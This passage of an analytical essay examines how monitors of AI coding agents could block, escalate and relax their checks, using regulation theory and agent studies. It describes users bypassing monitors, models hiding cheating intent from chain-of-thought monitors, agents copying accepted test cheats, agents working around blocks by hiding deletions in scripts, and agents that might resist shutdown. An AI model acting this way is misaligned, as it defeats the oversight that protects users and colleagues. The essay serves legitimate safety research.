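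A company can keep the monitor on by removing the user's choice. Anthropic lets administrators set the mode for a whole organisation, and one customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. But the hospital studies suggest that people will then find other workarounds. A developer whose agent can't delete the branches may copy the command into an ordinary, unmonitored terminal or move the work to a different agent. The company's monitoring record would then leave out the riskiest actions.

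### Showing that friction is the cause

Neither company's figures show that friction made users turn off the checks. People may bypass the checks because they work in a sandbox, have copied a colleague's settings or prefer to take risks. The growth in allow-rules is also weak evidence. A rule stays in place once someone has written it, so the share of users with at least one will tend to rise over time even if prompts become no more annoying.

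Hospitals have struggled with the same question for longer. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often blame alert fatigue for the limited effect of clinical software but define the term poorly. A doctor who dismisses an alert may be tired of alerts, or may have read it and correctly judged that it didn't apply. Developers who approve nearly every prompt may likewise be tired of prompts, or may have read them and correctly judged that the actions were fine.

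A convincing test would vary how many harmless actions a monitor blocks while keeping the share of harmful actions it catches the same. Researchers could randomly assign users to two such versions, then compare how many people in each group turn the monitor off or write broad rules, and how much harm occurs across all their sessions. Leaving out sessions without a monitor would hide any harm that resulted from turning it off. Because serious harm is rare, the researchers could also insert fake dangerous commands that never run, as Anthropic did in its study of testers, and record how many would have got through.

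Anthropic's rollout could provide weaker but quicker evidence. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans but remained optional for Enterprise customers. If friction leads users to bypass checks, the share of sessions with checks off should have fallen more on individual and Team plans. Researchers would need to check that the two groups were following similar trends before the change, because Enterprise customers differ in other ways and users who had already chosen a default kept it unless they agreed to switch.

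The timing of individual decisions would also help show why users turn off the checks. If they often do so within minutes of a false block, and rarely after a correct one, friction is a likely cause. If they mostly do so before starting a long job, regardless of earlier blocks, fewer false alarms may not change their behaviour. Loosening the monitor would then let more harmful actions through without getting users to keep the checks on.

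## Which findings carry over to AI agents

Responsive regulation relies on the regulated party remembering how the regulator treated it, wanting to avoid sanctions and understanding reasons. The party's conduct also has to reveal something about its motives, and the regulator needs a credible final sanction. These conditions hold well enough for most firms. An AI agent meets only some of them, but the person or firm that runs it meets most of the others. A finding about firms may therefore apply to whoever runs the agent even if it doesn't apply to the agent itself.

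### Acting before the harm is done

Regulators mostly act after a violation, so they usually have to rely on deterrence. An inspector may find a locked fire exit months after someone locked it, and can then only influence what the managers do next. An agent monitor can check a command before it runs and block it, which prevents even a first violation, whether or not a penalty would deter the agent.

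Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examine UK rules on online content, data protection and financial services, along with the EU's AI Act, in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They argue that these rules are based on the assumption that people in a regulated firm can foresee and control the risks the firm creates. That assumption is weaker when an agent chooses its own way to reach a goal, which makes supervision after the event a poor way to manage risk.

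A monitor can't always act before harm occurs. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) lists four conditions for enforcing a rule while an agent is running. The monitor must be able to observe the event beforehand, the rule must be clear enough to decide the case, the interruption must be tolerable, and a later review must come too late. If the shared repository holds the only copy of a branch, the deletion clearly meets every condition except the second, because whether it is allowed depends on what the user meant by "old branches". A report that subtly misleads a colleague is even harder to stop, since no clear rule identifies it in advance. People may have to find such harm afterwards and try to prevent it from happening again.

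What an agent does after a successful block also matters. It is still running and may try another route, and a new session may propose the same deletion the next day.

### Three routes to later conduct

A response can change what happens next through the agent's current context, through further training, or through the person or firm that runs the agent.

The first route is quick because a refusal enters the prompt and the agent reads it before choosing its next action. The effect normally ends with the session, unless the software saves notes for the next one.

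Training is slower but can affect every copy of a model. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) treats a lower reward in training as one counterpart of a fine. But Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who penalized models in training whenever a monitor found evidence of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Training a model on a monitor's verdicts could have the same effect.

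In the third route, which regulators already know, a fine, a lawsuit or an angry customer can lead a firm to narrow an agent's permissions or choose a different model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit is unlikely to deter the agents involved, but it could change how the company tests future agents.

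The table gives a rough assessment of each condition on each route.

| Condition | Agent in its current session | Model in further training | Person or firm that runs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers earlier dealings | While they remain in the prompt or saved notes | As changed tendencies | Yes |
| Minds the sanction | Depends on the model and its instructions | The penalty changes the model directly | Usually |
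| Understands reasons | Often | Does not need to | Yes |
| Reveals its motives | Poorly in one action, better over many | Better, because researchers can rerun cases | Sometimes |
| Faces a credible final sanction | The monitor can end the run | The developer can withdraw the model | Depends on the law |

The evidence on how firms respond to penalties therefore applies most directly to the last column. But Reed and colleagues point out that knowledge of an agent's risks is spread across the company that trained the model, those that adapted it and the firm that uses it. A fine can't make a firm fix a flaw that only the model's developer knows about, so a penalty works best on whoever can fix it.

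### Prevention and sanctions in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested whether sanctions could replace prevention among agents. They ran four preregistered studies with 79 runs in a simulated town. The town was based on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a population of Grok agents had died out within four days. The new town had ten agents, all using the same newer Grok model. Each agent had its own profile and took one turn per simulated hour. Four of the 39 available tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

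Under strict prevention, software refused any call to those four tools. Under sanctions, the crime went ahead, but a victim or witness could report it. If the report was proven, the offender lost influence, which determined how much it earned from work. In one version, the chance that a report was proven matched how often Australian police took legal action over similar crimes, such as 30% for a punch. In the other, a signed record of every action proved any report of a real crime.

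The first study compared no enforcement, a signed record that nobody used, strict prevention, and a rule that allowed a limited number of each crime. Strict prevention refused 87 attempts, and no crimes occurred in any of the three runs. The unused record made no meaningful difference. In one run with the limited allowance, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching, so a rule that covers only the most common harm may just lead agents to switch to another.

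The second and third studies compared prevention with sanctions. The table gives total crimes over five runs. One agent, Anchor, had the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" in its profile, so the table also shows crimes by the other nine agents.

| Condition | Second study: all crimes | Second study: without Anchor | Third study: all crimes | Third study: without Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
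| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | not run | not run |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 154 | 28 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 260 | 9 | 118 | 11 |
| Strict prevention | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

In the second study, agents could report a crime only at the police station, and they rarely went there. In the third, they could report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third. In four of the third study's five pairs of runs, the run with certain proof had fewer crimes.

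Sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. In the third study, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or about one turn. The same agent offended again after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight came in the last two hours of a run. Anchor received 54 of the sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, which its profile called for. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

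But these sanctions might not have deterred a calculating agent either. The researchers roughly estimated that intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence and that a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected penalty was about 69 points. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes, or about 78% if proof was uncertain. The study therefore can't fully distinguish an agent that ignores penalties from one that weighs them and still finds crime worthwhile.

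The other nine agents may have responded to the threat. They committed fewer crimes under sanctions than under no enforcement, and fewer still when proof was certain. They received only three sanctions in the third study, so their own experience of punishment can't explain much of the difference. They also read in their prompts whether a reported crime "may be proven" or "is always proven", and that wording may have influenced them more than the enforcement did. Results varied widely between runs with identical rules, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did no significance tests.

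The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town's enforcement. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes, and it upheld none of the 42 complaints about them but all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. The other organisations' agents didn't respond to the cheating by giving up on reports or retaliating.

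In the branch example, if the user switches off the monitor, the colleagues whose work is at risk can't switch it back on. A rule in the shared repository that blocked the deletion would protect them whichever agent or monitor the user chose.

The studies used only one model, with three to five short runs per condition, and one dominant offender whose instructions encouraged conflict. Two of the researchers designed the protocol they tested, and all three designed its system of rules, although they published their data and reported every run. The result of zero under strict prevention was almost automatic, because refusing the four tools left the agents no way to attack the software. Agents could still insult or mislead one another, and nobody measured how much prevention hindered the honest ones. A monitor that has to judge whether a deletion is harmful will sometimes be wrong.

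### Whether an agent can mind a sanction

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines the tools that law and economics use to control human agents, such as employees and company directors, and explains why ordinary sanctions may not work on AI agents. Fines work because people want money and prison works because they want freedom, but AI agents do not value either by default.

A developer could try to build an agent that cares about money or freedom, but Kolt argues this could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled a user's. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down, which would weaken the most useful sanction.

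Kolt also argues that penalties often address the wrong problem, because they are meant to correct bad motives while many of an agent's failures come from a lack of competence. If a customer-service agent misstates a company's refund policy because it has never handled such a case, a penalty doesn't teach it the policy. An incompetent firm, by contrast, can hire a consultant to avoid the next fine.

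Some agents change their behaviour when they expect punishment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a simulation, Law in Silico, in which agents committed fewer crimes when they believed punishment would be harsher. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), however, punishment slightly reduced cooperation. The agents played a game in which each could contribute to a shared pot and then pay to punish others. Punishment sustains contributions among people, but these agents often punished the more generous players. They ran on much smaller models than current coding agents do, so the result may not apply to coding agents.

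Prevention can still work better when agents have a memory and an interest in the outcome. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, told 18 agents to care only about their own gains and had them trade for 200 rounds. The agents could see how each partner had treated them before. Ng and Shen compared eight conditions, including one in which agents could pay to punish cheats and one with a court. The best condition had a mediator that could carry out both sides of a trade, so neither agent could take the goods and deliver nothing.

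Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, gives a reason to use graduated sanctions even on agents they don't deter. The paper proposes rules for a store of knowledge that many agents write and review. Violations lead first to warnings, then to limits on how often an agent can contribute, then to suspended privileges and eventually a ban. Johnson expects these sanctions to deter agents that remember them and operators who pay attention. They should also limit the damage other agents do, because those agents can contribute less often even if they don't know why.

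This answers part of Kolt's objection. A restriction doesn't depend on the agent fearing it, and at the higher levels the system also notifies the agent's operator, who can repair the agent. But Johnson's simulation never applied the sanctions, so it provides no evidence that they work. The results from the simulated town support the general idea, since refusals stopped Anchor's crimes and penalties did not.

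### What agents learn from a rejected cheat

Experiments on feedback after a block suggest that agents often understand reasons. Vaid's study shows that agents also learn from how a system treats other agents, and that they may not learn the intended lesson.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

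When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. If the record showed that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of these agents cheated, compared with 4% if it showed only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat gave weak protection against later agents cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. It is hard to tell how many would have cheated anyway, because in another experiment, agents with no examples to copy cheated between 6% and 44% of the time, depending on whether their instructions said that code that passed the tests would be accepted.

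Another experiment came closer to testing general deterrence. The record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the teammate's cheat and that the teammate had been penalised. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%, but most agents still cheated. Because the note reported the reversal and the penalty together, the effect of the penalty alone is unknown.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. By contrast, people who hear that another factory was fined don't usually learn how to repeat the offence. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

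Warnings from honest agents worked better if the system had not already accepted the cheat. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted it, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the system had accepted it, 82% cheated despite the warning. Persuasion can therefore work on agents, but a single mistaken approval can undermine it. If a monitor lets one agent delete a shared branch, other agents that read the log may conclude that such deletions are allowed, so the mistake may do more harm than the loss of that branch.

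The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task included a test that honest code could not pass, which is an unusually strong temptation to cheat, and no task involved destroying anyone's work.

### What an agent remembers

Tit for tat works only on a party that expects to deal with the regulator again. If an agent carries nothing from one session to the next and has no stake in later sessions, a strict response now can't deter it later. Johnson notes that such an agent may not even know about a sanction.

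In Vaid's experiments, after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no such example. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. A bad example therefore lost most of its influence when the conversation ended. What an agent learns from a block may fade just as quickly, but Vaid didn't test that.

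*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that run for long periods, remember past interactions and adapt. A monitor could treat such an agent more like a firm if the agent also responds to how the monitor treats it.

A monitor can also keep a record of past sessions when the agent can't. If it notes that one model tends to interpret vague requests about branches too broadly, it can check that model's new sessions more carefully. Two sessions with the same model and instructions may well have the same faults, which a regulator can't assume of two nursing homes. The record can therefore help prevent mistakes even though it doesn't deter anyone.

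### Motives and the final sanction

A monitor can seldom tell from a single deletion whether an agent is overeager, mistaken, hijacked or misaligned. Johnson proposes looking for patterns in the agent's errors. Random errors in many kinds of work suggest a broken agent, while errors that consistently favour one outcome suggest a hostile one. Johnson would quarantine a broken agent, giving its work less weight without escalating the sanctions against it. If nobody repaired it in time, the ordinary sanctions would apply.

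Experiments in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) support judging a whole record. Agents competed at selling products, answering users or catching fish, and could report one another for breaking the rules. The researchers made half of the agents bad, using harmful training data or hostile prompts. At first, the system removed any agent that was reported. Bad agents then filed false reports against their competitors, and in two of the three settings the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

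Ye and Steinhardt replaced this rule with a reliability score for each agent, which fell faster with each repeated false report. Their best version removed bad agents just as successfully while removing half as many good ones. This is some of the best evidence here for escalation among agents, but it doesn't show that escalation deterred any of them. Repeated misconduct helped the system distinguish occasional mistakes from systematic abuse, and removal worked without agents having to change their behavior to avoid it.

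A monitor can also remove an agent more easily than most regulators can close a firm, which may be politically impossible. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which concerns AI agents in finance, describes intermediate steps, starting with closer monitoring, then reduced authority and a sandbox, before a controlled shutdown.

Shutdown has limits as a final sanction. Kolt points out that stopping an agent may be very disruptive if important work depends on it, and that a capable agent might resist. A user can also start another copy in seconds, so ending one run achieves little if the cause of the problem lies in the model or its instructions. Some agents may have no traceable owner. Leibo and colleagues compare these to ships, which a court can seize when the owner is out of reach, and suggest that a court could seize an agent's funds or halt its software.

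### Escalation within one session

None of these studies tests a monitor that escalates its response to a coding agent during a single session, so the following is an inference from the evidence on firms and agents.

Suppose the agent proposes to delete every old branch in the shared repository, including three that exist nowhere else. Ayres and Braithwaite would usually have a regulator start with persuasion, partly because the firm's reaction shows whether a stronger response is needed. But if the monitor only warns the agent, the first sign that the agent ignores warnings may be the loss of the branches. Blocking the deletion and explaining why also shows how the agent reacts to an explanation, and it keeps the branches intact. The monitor should therefore start by blocking an irreversible action, even if the agent has behaved perfectly so far. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively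 Discriminatory* makes a similar point about risk scores, that low risk on other factors should not offset the power to do something irreversible.

The agent's next step then provides evidence about what went wrong.

| After the block, the agent | What it suggests | What the monitor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user which branches to delete | It had misjudged the request | Follow the user's answer |
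| Proposes to delete only local branches that have shared copies | It understood the reason | Judge the new command on its merits |
| Sends the same command again | It missed the reason, or the monitor lacks information | Block again and ask the user |
| Hides the deletion in a script | It is working around the block | Hold every action that could change the shared repository |
| Follows a planted instruction to use a colleague's password | Someone has hijacked it | Cut off its access and end the run |

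A workaround deserves much more weight than an ordinary denial. Suppose that 1% of agents that receive this block will keep pursuing the deletion whatever the monitor tells them, and that they attempt a workaround 80% of the time. The other 99% misread the request and attempt one only 5% of the time. Each attempted workaround multiplies the odds that the agent is a persistent one by 0.80/0.05 = 16. After one and two workarounds, the odds are

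$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 16 \approx 0.16 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 16^2 \approx 2.6$$

or probabilities of about 14% and 72%. These inputs are invented, and the calculation treats the attempts as independent. But it shows why a monitor should not simply count denials, as Claude Code's limits do. Two unrelated false alarms may say almost nothing about the agent, while two attempts to get around the same block say a lot. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, similarly argue that the probability of a violation depends on the run so far as well as the proposed action.

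The stronger response should cover only the actions that the evidence concerns. If an agent tries to get around the block on the shared repository, the monitor should more closely check any action that can change the repository, but still let the agent search files and run tests on the user's machine. Restricting those too would stop harmless work without making the repository's branches any safer.

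The monitor should loosen its checks when new information shows that the danger has passed or never existed. If the user names the three branches and confirms that they should be deleted, the monitor can allow that deletion. If it blocked the command only because it hadn't found a backup, it should return to normal checks once it finds one. If the agent narrows its plan after an explanation, the monitor should evaluate the new plan afresh.

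Regulators ease enforcement partly to reward a firm for complying, but an agent may not respond to such a reward. The stronger reason for a monitor to ease its checks is that unnecessary ones slow or derail useful work. It should still keep the earlier attempt on record, because a misaligned agent could behave well for a while to get easier treatment. The monitor should therefore never switch from blocking to warning on a deletion that would destroy the only copy of some data just because the agent has behaved well since the last block.

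Good behaviour is even weaker evidence after a hijacking, because the planted instructions may still be in the prompt. The monitor could instead end the session and start a new one without them, which no regulator can do to a firm. The agent would lose some progress, and someone would first need to check its saved notes, which could carry the problem into the new session.

If a colleague has a recent copy of all three branches, the monitor can start with a warning instead. If the agent insists and the deletion turns out to be a mistake, the monitor has good reason to block the agent's next deletion in the shared repository.
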